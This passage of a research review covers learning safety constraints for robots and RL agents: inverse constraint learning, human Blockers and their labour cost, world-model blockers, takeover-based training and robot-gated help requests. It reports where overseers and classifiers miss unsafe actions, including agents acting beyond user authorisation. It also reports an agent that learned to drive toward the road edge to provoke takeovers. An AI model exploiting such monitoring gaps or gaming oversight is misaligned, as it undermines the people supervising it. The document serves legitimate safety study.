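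Chou and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any number of demonstrations. If the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, every state that safe demonstrations can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the unsafe region's edge. In continuous time, only states on the edge can be proved unsafe. For example, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and acting five times a second covers 30 centimetres per step. Suppose its demonstrator steers it around a flower bed four metres wide. Any route to the middle of the bed first passes through the outer 30 centimetres, so a ban on this ring explains the detour as well as a ban on the whole bed.

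The ring is enough for the same robot, which can't reach the middle without crossing it, but a faster robot could jump over the ring in one step. In practice the method often proves even less. If the expert minimises distance, a straight drive alongside a wall gives no information about it, because there is no shorter route for the wall to block.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Demonstrations from an unconstrained maximum-entropy expert determine the reward up to a class of changes that leave the best policy the same, but this is generally not true when the expert has safety constraints. They also show that, under mild conditions, a constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose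 reward includes a suitable penalty on the constrained quantity, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier. It is therefore impossible to tell from behaviour in one setting whether the expert is obeying a limit or weighing a penalty against reward.

The difference between a penalty and a constraint matters when the setting changes. Suppose a learner infers a penalty of 1.5 units each for entering A and B. The shortcut then totals 6 units and the detour 5, so the robot takes the detour, as the person did. If roadworks add four moves to the detour, the robot will take the shortcut, whereas a robot with the true constraint will not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, even when the constraints are known, an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant, so copying the expert's behaviour in one setting is not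 enough.

### Using demonstrations of several tasks

The delivery to the shop showed that demonstrations of another task can settle what repeated demonstrations of the first one cannot. Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). Each task i has its own known reward, its own expert policy π_E,i and its own learned policy π_i, but all of them share a single cost function c. The algorithm chooses c to maximise

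Σ_i [J_c(π_i) − J_c(π_E,i)],

so that the cost is high where the learned policies go and low where the experts go. It then retrains every policy under the new constraint and repeats. A cell that looks suspicious in one task loses its cost if an expert enters it in another, so the shared constraint forbids less by mistake. Each round requires a policy for every task, so the saving in ambiguity costs more computation.

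Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a variation of this method to train a barrier function. Their filter changes an unsafe controller's actions only as much as necessary to keep the system within the barrier. They ran it on one task at a time, and the expert demonstrations came from other controllers. With 100 demonstrations of a simulated car, the filtered controller collided in 1.8% of runs. With 60 demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor, it collided in 17.1%, compared with 1.5% for a barrier trained on the true safety labels. A slower version of the training reduced the quadrotor's rate to 9.3%.

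Yang and Sibai also draw on a proof that an ideal version of this inference recovers both the failure states and the states from which failure is unavoidable. For the delivery robot, these include hitting a pedestrian and driving at full speed a metre away from one. Including the unavoidable cases is useful for safety, but it makes the constraint depend on how quickly the robot can stop, so a heavier robot would need a wider margin.

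These methods assume that each task's reward is known. Lindner and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023). They describe each policy π by a vector f(π) of expected feature totals, such as seconds spent close to people and seconds spent on the road. If the cost is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w, then J_c(π) = w · f(π), and the constraint is w · f(π) ≤ d.

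One safe demonstrated policy might spend 20 seconds close to people and none on the road, and another might spend none close to people and 30 seconds on the road. Any weighted average of their two vectors also satisfies the inequality, because the average of two numbers no greater than d is no greater than d. A policy that spends 10 seconds close to people and 15 on the road is therefore safe whatever w and d are, but one that spends 20 seconds close to people and 30 on the road may not be.

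With more demonstrations, the safe set is their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of their vectors. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators were inefficient, provided they were safe. However, somebody has to choose features that capture the danger, and with k features the hull has no volume until it contains at least k + 1 demonstrated policies. The resulting constraint is also only soft.

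Experts may also differ in what they want. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed ten trajectories from a simulated expert that preferred grass with ten from one that preferred rocks. Both experts avoided water. The algorithm sorts the trajectories by preference while it searches for constraints common to both groups. It correctly ruled out the water, but it also ruled out some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited.

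Modelling the two preferences separately helped only slightly. Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm found 95.5% of the forbidden cells when it assumed two kinds of expert and 93.5% when it assumed one, a gap much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The designer also has to specify the number of kinds of expert in advance.

### Generating the shortcuts that the expert refused

The neural loop discovers tempting shortcuts by letting an agent take them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate them in a learned model instead. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, works as follows:

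1. Train a neural network on the expert's demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the actions, producing 64 variations.
3. Use the network to predict where each variation would lead, and add up its reward, including an estimate of the reward after the last step.
4. Keep the variations that would have earned more than the expert's own actions.
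5. Train the constraint to mark these variations as unsafe and the demonstrations as safe.

As with the delivery grid, if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, any variation that earns more reward must break the constraint somewhere. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, but when Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraints, between 92% and 100% contained a violation, depending on the task.

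The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a solution to a constrained problem is optimal. They imply that if a small change in the expert's action would earn more reward but the expert doesn't make it, the action must already be at the limit set by a constraint. For example, if driving faster always earns more reward and the expert holds a steady 1 metre per second, the speed limit is probably 1 metre per second.

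The method needs both the synthetic variations and the KKT conditions. On a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, the true constraint allowed 77% of the transitions in a test dataset (a transition is one step, from a state and action to the next state). A constraint trained with both allowed 68%, while one trained only on the synthetic variations allowed none and one trained only with the KKT conditions allowed 99%. On another robot, the overcautious version trained only on the synthetic variations produced no violations but earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 for the full method.

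In the main comparison, the method learned from about 50,000 safe expert transitions per task, in 50 trajectories. The other methods, which also learn from fixed datasets, received the same data plus 200,000 transitions of worse behaviour that could include violations. The table shows the average number of steps that violated the constraint per 1,000-step episode, over ten training runs.

| Simulated robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | SMODICE | Counterfactual KKT |
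|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, forward speed | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Four legs, joint speeds | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
| One leg, foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Two legs, forward speed | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations on every task than ICSDICE, the main competing method, which also infers a constraint. SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for some of their tests, had fewer violations than Counterfactual KKT on the last task but earned substantially less reward there. The constraints are hard limits, so any violation is a failure. Even by the 2019 benchmark's looser standard of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, Counterfactual KKT passes on only three of the five tasks.

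The claim that the method needs no unsafe data also applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues used the larger dataset of worse behaviour to train the final policies for their own method too, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. A designer with only safe demonstrations would have to obtain the policy in some other way.

The method also depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one learned by a network, violations rose on all five tasks, to about two to six times their previous level. Training the network to also match the slope of the true reward reduced most of the violation counts considerably, but this requires the true reward's formula, which the learned reward was supposed to replace.

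A learner needs far less data when the form of the constraint is known. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues specified the form of the limit, for instance a wall at an unknown position, and gave the learner a single expert trajectory. It placed one robot's wall at −2.98 instead of −3 and another's at −2.05, an error on the cautious side. If an engineer can specify what kind of limit to look for, people may be spared most of the demonstrating.

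### Human hours and simulated trial

Few of the demonstrations in these experiments came from people, but collecting them from people would require only modest labour. The delivery robot takes five steps a second, so 50,000 transitions correspond to less than three hours of driving.

| Experiment | Expert | Safe demonstrations | Other experience or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search on a grid | Simulated | 100 | Exact model of the grid |
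| Greedy search, obstacle on the floor | 16 people | Walks around the obstacle | Walks without the obstacle |
| Neural loop | Simulated | 1, 10 or 45 | Repeated trial in a simulator, with violations |
| Barrier functions | Controllers | 60 to 150 where stated | Unsafe controller and known dynamics |
| Mixed preferences | Simulated | 20 | Model of the grid |
| Counterfactual KKT, five robots | Simulated | 50 per task | Known reward and learned dynamics |

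The only other human experts in these studies were people who drove a simulated car for Chou and colleagues, steering around a box and between trees. People do not drive optimally, so a lower-cost route may be a safe one the driver overlooked. Chou and colleagues therefore treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the driver's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily to zero. The error in the recovered constraint was still the largest in any of their experiments.

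Counterfactual KKT can have the same problem. If a person drives slowly out of habit, a faster variation earns more reward, so the method may label it unsafe. A few hours of demonstrations from a near-optimal program are therefore weak evidence of how many hours an ordinary driver would need to record.

Computation replaces part of the human work. The neural loop needs only 45 demonstrations for the four-legged robot because the agent generates the missing bad examples itself by trying shortcuts in the simulator. Avoiding real collisions therefore requires a simulator with realistic pedestrians, and building one takes skilled human labour that isn't included in the number of demonstrations.

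Counterfactual KKT avoids this exploration and takes only 5 to 10 minutes of computing per training run, but its model of the world learns only from careful behaviour. The model can predict how fast the robot will move after a stronger push on the throttle, because the demonstrations contain similar pushes. But they contain no example of a pedestrian jumping aside as the robot cuts in, so its prediction of what happens next is a guess. Zhang and colleagues list this reliance on predictions outside the demonstrated behaviour as one of the method's limitations.

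The same number of demonstrations also has to cover more in a larger environment. When Shah and colleagues enlarged their grid from 25 to 100 cells but kept the number of demonstrations at 20, their algorithm wrongly forbade a slightly larger share of the allowed cells. That grid had the same few kinds of terrain throughout. If a new environment has new kinds of constraint, someone must demonstrate those before any of these methods can infer them.

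## A human who blocks unsafe actions, and a classifier that takes over

Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so a method that infers a constraint from them has to guess which actions are dangerous. A person watching the agent can label those actions directly. If the delivery robot is about to drive into a crowd early in its training, a supervisor can block the command before it reaches the motors. This prevents the collision and produces an example of a forbidden action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier could learn from such examples and then take over from the supervisor. They also made the first estimate of how many hours of supervision harder problems would require.

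They call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The robot may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit anyone. This is a hard constraint, and nobody has to write it down, because the overseer's decisions define it. The scheme works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The person lets the action through or, if it is catastrophic, sends a safe action instead.
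3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
4. The system records s, a and whether the person blocked the action.
5. A classifier called the Blocker trains on these records to predict the person's decisions.
6. Once the Blocker predicts well on decisions held back from its training, it replaces the person permanently.

The Blocker is a learned overseer that can mistakenly let a catastrophe through or stop a harmless action. Saunders and colleagues first set its threshold so low that it blocked far too much, then raised it until the agent could learn the task.

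### Three Atari games

Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers themselves. They watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Catastrophes with oversight |
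|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner it died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, which oversight cut to 0.0001, or one death in every 10,000 frames. That is a large improvement if the constraint is soft, but a hard constraint allows no deaths. The agent found cases that an early Blocker misjudged, and 20 minutes spent correcting labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The correction took little labour, but someone first had to notice the deaths, which would have been collisions if the agent had been operating on a pavement.

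All three hazards were easy to supervise because the overseer could avert them at the last moment. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. An overseer who wanted to prevent the loss of a point would have to understand the game, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Supervising a heavy delivery robot with a long braking distance is closer to this second case.

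The Pong results suggest that human oversight need not be repeated for every agent. Saunders and colleagues used the Blocker to oversee agents with different networks, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every catastrophe. If this held for harder constraints, one period of human oversight could protect many agents doing the same task.

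### Forgetting learned caution

Under this plan, the Blocker has to stay in place even after the agent has learned to behave. Saunders and colleagues tried a version in which, after the period of human oversight, the agent was penalised for catastrophes but no longer blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

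Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already described the cause in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. An agent's neural network keeps adjusting to its recent experience. Once the agent stops making a mistake, examples of the mistake become rare or disappear from that experience. Without them, the network's low estimate of the action eventually drifts upwards, and the agent repeats the mistake and has to learn from the penalty again. A delivery robot trained this way to avoid pedestrians would still hit one from time to time.

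To check this explanation in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophic action while the Blocker was there to stop it. The attempts could have come from continued learning or from randomness, because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the researchers switched off each in turn. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

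| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. A designer could therefore freeze the policy and perhaps do without the Blocker, but a frozen policy can't adapt when the environment changes.

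To remedy this, Lipton and colleagues keep dangerous states in a separate store that newer experience never pushes out. They train a second network on this store to predict whether a catastrophe is near, and use its prediction to reduce the agent's reward. Their agent has to cause catastrophes to fill the store, but a human who blocks actions could supply the examples without the harm. The Blocker doesn't forget in this way, because its training ends before it takes over.

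Newer algorithms still have the problem. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, gave a simulated robot arm a series of household tasks and penalised it for tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from working a tap to pressing a button, violations by a standard constrained algorithm jumped, although the rule about the mug had stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. A method that penalised both violations and changes to important parts of the network avoided the jumps, but it succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the standard algorithm. The simulator computed the penalties, and no human overseer took part.

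### The labour formula

If a person examines N_all observations and spends t_human seconds on each, the oversight takes

C = t_human × N_all.

Most of those observations are safe, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones to learn from. Call that number N_cat, and let ρ = N_all / N_cat be the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe the agent attempts. Then

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

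In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker trained on 120 of these attempts. Collecting them therefore took the overseer about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds), or roughly two minutes per attempt.

The examples came so quickly because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out of the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues considered what would have happened if the agent had been this careful from the start. Teaching the classifier even the simple rule that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching round the clock, with 22 hours between examples.

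Saunders and colleagues' other extrapolation concerns Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. The hazards are hard to reach, and they estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge. The overseer would have to watch until it did, which they estimated would take a year or more. The table shows the calculation for 0.8 seconds, the speed measured in Pong, and for 0.1 seconds, which they treat as the limit of human speed.

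| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations | Hours | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, beginner agent | 0.8 | 19,920 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Pong, careful agent | 0.8 | 12 million | 2,667 | 67 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.1 | 100 million | 2,778 | 69 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.8 | 100 million | 22,222 | 556 |

The figure in the last row is almost eleven years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

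### Why a safer agent makes its overseer dearer to train

Progress in reinforcement learning does not automatically reduce this labour. An agent that learns quickly would reach the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge sooner, which shortens the time a human must watch. But it would also learn quickly to avoid them, which raises ρ and gives the overseer fewer examples of mistakes per hour, so the Blocker takes longer to train.

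This happened on a small scale in Space Invaders. The player starts at the left of the screen, near the first of three barriers. When the overseer blocked shots at that barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples at those two would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. A delivery robot that learns early on to avoid school gates would likewise give its Blocker few examples of them to learn from.

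One option is to train the Blocker on a reckless agent and then use it to oversee a careful one. The person stops the reckless agent's worst actions, so in principle its recklessness does no harm, and the transfer between agents in Pong suggests that this can work for a simple hazard. But the more dangerous actions an agent proposes, the more chances the person has to miss one. An unskilled agent's mistakes may also differ from a skilled agent's. A robot that can barely steer will drive straight at people, while a skilled one may cut in front of a cyclist at speed, a case that would be missing from the Blocker's training data. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that explore aggressively at first, which is a step towards deliberately searching for dangerous cases.

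### How far the estimate still holds

Human speed determines only one term in the formula. Going from 0.8 seconds to the 0.1-second limit would cut the total hours by a factor of eight. Dividing the work among many people shortens the wait but leaves the total hours unchanged. Counting fewer frames as observations could reduce the hours further. The Space Invaders agent chose one action for every four frames, and if a person checked only those choices, the figures for Montezuma's Revenge would fall by a factor of four.

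N_cat depends on the classifier and on how complicated the hazard is. The Pong Blocker was a tiny image network, with two convolutional layers of four filters each, trained only on the labelled frames. A network already trained to recognise objects might need far fewer examples. If 12 were enough instead of 120, and the person worked at the 0.1-second limit, the careful Pong agent would need 33 hours of watching instead of 110 days. The 110-day figure therefore reflects the technology of 2017 as well as the demands of human oversight.

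ρ is the term with no ceiling. If the agent attempted a catastrophe only once in 10 million observations, the same improved classifier and the same fast overseer would need more than 3,300 hours. Better classifiers reduce the cost by some factor, but rarer catastrophes can increase it by any factor. The overseer can escape this only by getting examples from somewhere other than the agent's ordinary behaviour.

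The formula also covers only one period of oversight. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that handing over completely to the Blocker might be impossible in many domains, because an agent may not encounter some situations until late in its training. Either the person must watch throughout, or a detector must recognise new situations and call the person back. If the robot's route changed ten times and each change required a new set of examples, the total would be ten times C. A detector could save most of the hours in between, but the person would not supervise any new situation it missed. *Trial without Error* therefore requires that such a detector miss no new kind of catastrophe.

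Nobody seems to have built a classifier that meets this standard. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma for robots, where continuous monitoring limits scale but removing it leaves no reliable response to unfamiliar failures. It considers letting either the operator or a learned system decide when a person should step in, and finds that neither has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

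### World models and starts near the hazard

Two follow-ups tried to reduce the human labour with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used one to plan, by simulating many random sequences of actions and taking the first action of the best sequence. A person blocked unsafe actions for at most 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per step, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes.

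They tested this on two small grids, one with squares of fire and one with an island surrounded by water. With 1,000 steps of data from the planner, the island Blocker classified 89% of its test cases correctly, compared with 78% for a Blocker trained on data from an ordinary agent. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. The planner's more varied behaviour probably gave the Blocker a wider range of examples.

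The 1,000-step Blocker also caught every unsafe move in its test set, yet the agent it supervised still went into the water 22 times, compared with 100 times for the same planning method without a Blocker. On the fire grid, there were 7 catastrophes with a Blocker and 49 without. The failures probably occurred in states that the test data did not cover. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to train a Blocker for every state an agent might reach, and that both environments were small.

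*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the world model for hazards that an overseer can't avert at the last moment. In one task, the agent steers a sliding puck that needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. Before each action, the method predicts up to ten steps of the agent's current behaviour and uses four Blockers to check whether any predicted state is dangerous. If one is, a planner takes over and finds a safer course. The person therefore only has to recognise the obstacle, because the model predicts which earlier actions lead to it.

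This meant each label took about 0.1 seconds. Oversight took about three hours each for the puck and a robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged robot. At that speed, three hours is 108,000 labels, over five times as many as in Pong. To keep ρ low, Xu and colleagues started some episodes near the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle too soon.

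The method caused fewer catastrophes than the original blocking scheme on tasks that required foresight, but it nearly eliminated them only with the puck. The hazards were also very simple: a forbidden rectangle, a vertical bar, two parallel boundaries and a single block in the way. Three to five hours is encouraging for a constraint that a person can recognise in a tenth of a second. Deciding whether a robot is passing too close to a frightened child takes longer, and starting the robot next to such a child to collect examples would be unacceptable.

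### Recent evidence from real blockers

The overseers in *Trial without Error* were researchers who knew exactly what to look for. Recent studies of ordinary people blocking an AI system mostly concern language-model agents that browse websites or run commands on a computer, and these agents are not learning by trial and error as the Atari agents were. In robotics, supervisors more often take over the controls, as in *PAKT* (2026), where an operator overrides a real robot while it learns.

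Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions, about 11 hours in total, in which 20 people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. They trained language models on these recordings to predict when a user would step in, much as the Blocker predicted its overseer's decisions. Excluding those who hardly ever intervened, users intervened on about one step in eight, so ρ was about 8 and examples were plentiful.

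However, people stepped in mainly to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not mentioned, or help with awkward web pages, and only occasionally to prevent an irreversible error. A model trained on these recordings can learn when a user wants a different brand of toothpaste, but the recordings contain very few catastrophes to learn from. The low ρ comes from counting every kind of intervention, and it would be much higher for dangerous actions alone.

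The formula also assumes that the overseer catches the unsafe actions the agent attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

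Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so people may be more careful in real work. The fall within a session is harder to explain away, and it bears directly on the labour formula. If an overseer catches only a share h of the attempted catastrophes, collecting N_cat examples takes

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat / h.

With h = 0.136, the 4.4 hours for Pong become 33, and the 110 days for the careful agent become more than two years. The extra time doesn't solve the problem, because every missed catastrophe enters the training data labelled "safe". Two researchers watching for obvious events that came every two minutes probably caught nearly all of them. An overseer who waits 22 hours between events is much more like the testers after their fiftieth request.

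Anthropic's classifier is a language model that applies written rules instead of imitating one person's recorded blocks. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human review with it where the stakes are high. An automated overseer can be much better than a tired person and still miss far too many unsafe actions to serve as a hard constraint.

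*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) replaces the human watcher with a classifier that allows an agent's action, refuses it or asks the user. The researchers trained it on 7,767 labelled steps and tested it on another 1,436. Two language models supplied the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements between them and checked all of the test data. The human labour needed for the training data therefore depends on how often the models disagree, not on how rarely the agent does something dangerous. But if both models make the same mistake about a training example, no person checks it.

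## Human takeovers, requests for help and robot fleets

When a supervisor blocks an action, the agent avoids one mistake but learns little about what it should have done instead. A takeover provides that information. If the delivery robot heads for a queue outside a bakery, the supervisor takes the controls, steers it round the queue and hands control back once the pavement is clear. The recording then shows that the robot's intended action was bad and that the person's action in the same place was better. It also suggests that the robot acted acceptably when nobody touched the controls, but this evidence is weak because a distracted supervisor may also leave the robot alone.

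### How a takeover changes the policy

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, turned this evidence into a training method called HACO. A person sits at a steering wheel and watches a simulated car drive through traffic. The agent receives no reward for driving well and no cost for crashing, so its only guidance comes from the person. Training works as follows:

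1. The agent proposes an action a_n in state s. The person lets it through or takes over with an action a_h, in which case the system records both.
2. A network Q estimates how good each action is. On every step of a takeover, training raises Q(s, a_h) and lowers Q(s, a_n).
3. On all steps, training also pulls the value of an action towards the discounted value of what follows it. An untouched stretch therefore gains value if it leads to states where good actions are available.
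4. The first step of each takeover incurs an intervention cost, C = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a_n and a_h when each is drawn as an arrow with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other.
5. A second network, Q_int, estimates the total intervention cost still to come. The policy learns to maximise Q − Q_int, plus a bonus for trying varied actions.

If the car accelerates straight ahead where the person brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the car is already braking when the person takes over, the cost is 0. People react late, so a flat cost would penalize an agent that had already begun to correct itself. When Li and colleagues tried a flat cost of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point.

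Q_int counts the cost of a takeover against the agent's earlier actions too. With a discount of 0.99 per step, chosen here for illustration, a cost of 2 at the takeover adds 1.98 to the expected cost one step earlier and 1.81 ten steps earlier. The policy therefore learns to avoid the actions that lead up to a mistake as well as the mistake itself. Without Q_int, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because forcing the person to take over increased its estimated value. When tested without a person to take over, that agent never reached its destination. But Q_int has a fixed weight in the objective, so it is a penalty rather than a constraint with a threshold.

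Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The person steered for 8,316 of those steps, or 28%, and the share fell as training went on. The car crashed about 30 times, compared with about 2,770 times for a conventional agent that learned from a reward with a crash penalty. Both reached their destination in just over 80% of test drives.

Much of this difference comes from the conventional agent's longer training, which took a million steps. HACO had 1.0 crashes per 1,000 steps and the conventional agent had 2.8, although the conventional agent's average includes the later period when it drove well. After training, HACO was no safer than the conventional agent when driving alone, averaging 0.79 crashes per test drive against 0.73. A person averaged 0.16.

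*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor method that sets the values directly. It trains the network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the overridden action −1, then spreads these values to the steps where the person did not intervene. Half of every training batch comes from takeovers, so the agent does not forget them as they become rare. In the same simulator, the person steered for 14,600 of 40,000 steps, and the car crashed 77 times during training. After training, it completed 86% of its test drives.

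Peng and colleagues also reran HACO, and this time it completed only 14% of its test drives. Their team shares three members with the original HACO team, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. The supervisor used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, which may have made the corrections cruder. Estimates of how much human time takeovers require may therefore hold only for the type of control and the supervisor tested.

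People found it exhausting to monitor and correct a car that chose its actions partly at random, so Peng and colleagues removed the randomness. In a second driving simulator, a version with random actions completed 20% of its test drives, compared with 73% for the version without them.

### Who decides when help is needed

Both methods are human-gated, meaning that the person decides when to take over. HG-DAgger is also human-gated. It is a variant of DAgger in which the robot copies the corrections a person makes during takeovers. The share of steps under human control understates the labour in all three methods, because the person must also watch between takeovers. HACO's supervisor, for example, steered for about 14 minutes but had to watch for all 50.

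In robot-gated learning, the robot calls for help when it needs it, and the person can do something else between calls. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two signals to decide when the robot should call. The first is novelty. The method trains several policies on different samples of the human data and measures how much their proposed actions vary, since policies tend to disagree in states unlike those in their training data. The second is risk, which is one minus a network's estimate of the chance that the robot will complete its task.

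The robot calls for help if either signal exceeds its threshold. It takes control back once its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which prevents control from switching back and forth. The supervisor chooses how often the robot may call. At a setting of 1%, each threshold is the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceed.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that has to thread a ring over a cylinder. SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, requests human help when it predicts that the robot and the person would choose different actions.

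| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per run | Human steps per run | Success when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger called least often but kept the person longest. To compare the two costs, Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

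where C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of human steps in each, and L is the time lost in switching attention, also counted in steps. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if a switch costs more than about eight steps. The formula leaves out watching, which is most of the work in HG-DAgger. There the supervisor also had to watch the robot's own 97 steps in each run.

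The robot needs both the novelty and risk signals. Without either one, the success rate fell to 49%. Novelty alone is not enough in narrow passages, because the robot may have seen the ring approach the cylinder many times and still be likely to jam it. However, "risk" here means the chance of failing the task. A delivery robot that brushes past a child and arrives on time would score as low-risk, so a designer concerned with safety needs a separate estimate of the chance of breaking the constraint.

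In a further experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated arms while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the arms completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 when the participants watched all three arms and chose when to step in. The participants also found more matching pairs of cards than with the other robot-gated methods. They still controlled an arm for 179 of the 350 steps, so three robots took up about half of one person's time.

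A newer method uses human interventions to learn when the robot should ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a network learns to give high scores to actions that differ substantially from the expert's and low scores to the expert's own. The robot asks for help when its intended action scores high. The network resembles the Blocker, except that it summons a person instead of stopping the action. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ substantially from the expert's, so it asks for help less often. The expert has to watch continuously only for the first two runs.

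This method completed 82% of its test drives in the driving simulator with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. However, the expert was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues list the absence of real people as a limitation. It may be a serious one, because when Peng and colleagues ran HG-DAgger in this simulator with a human supervisor, it completed under 5% of test drives after 51,000 steps. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a program, unlike a person, never gets tired and always corrects the same mistake in the same way.

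### Missed dangers and needless calls

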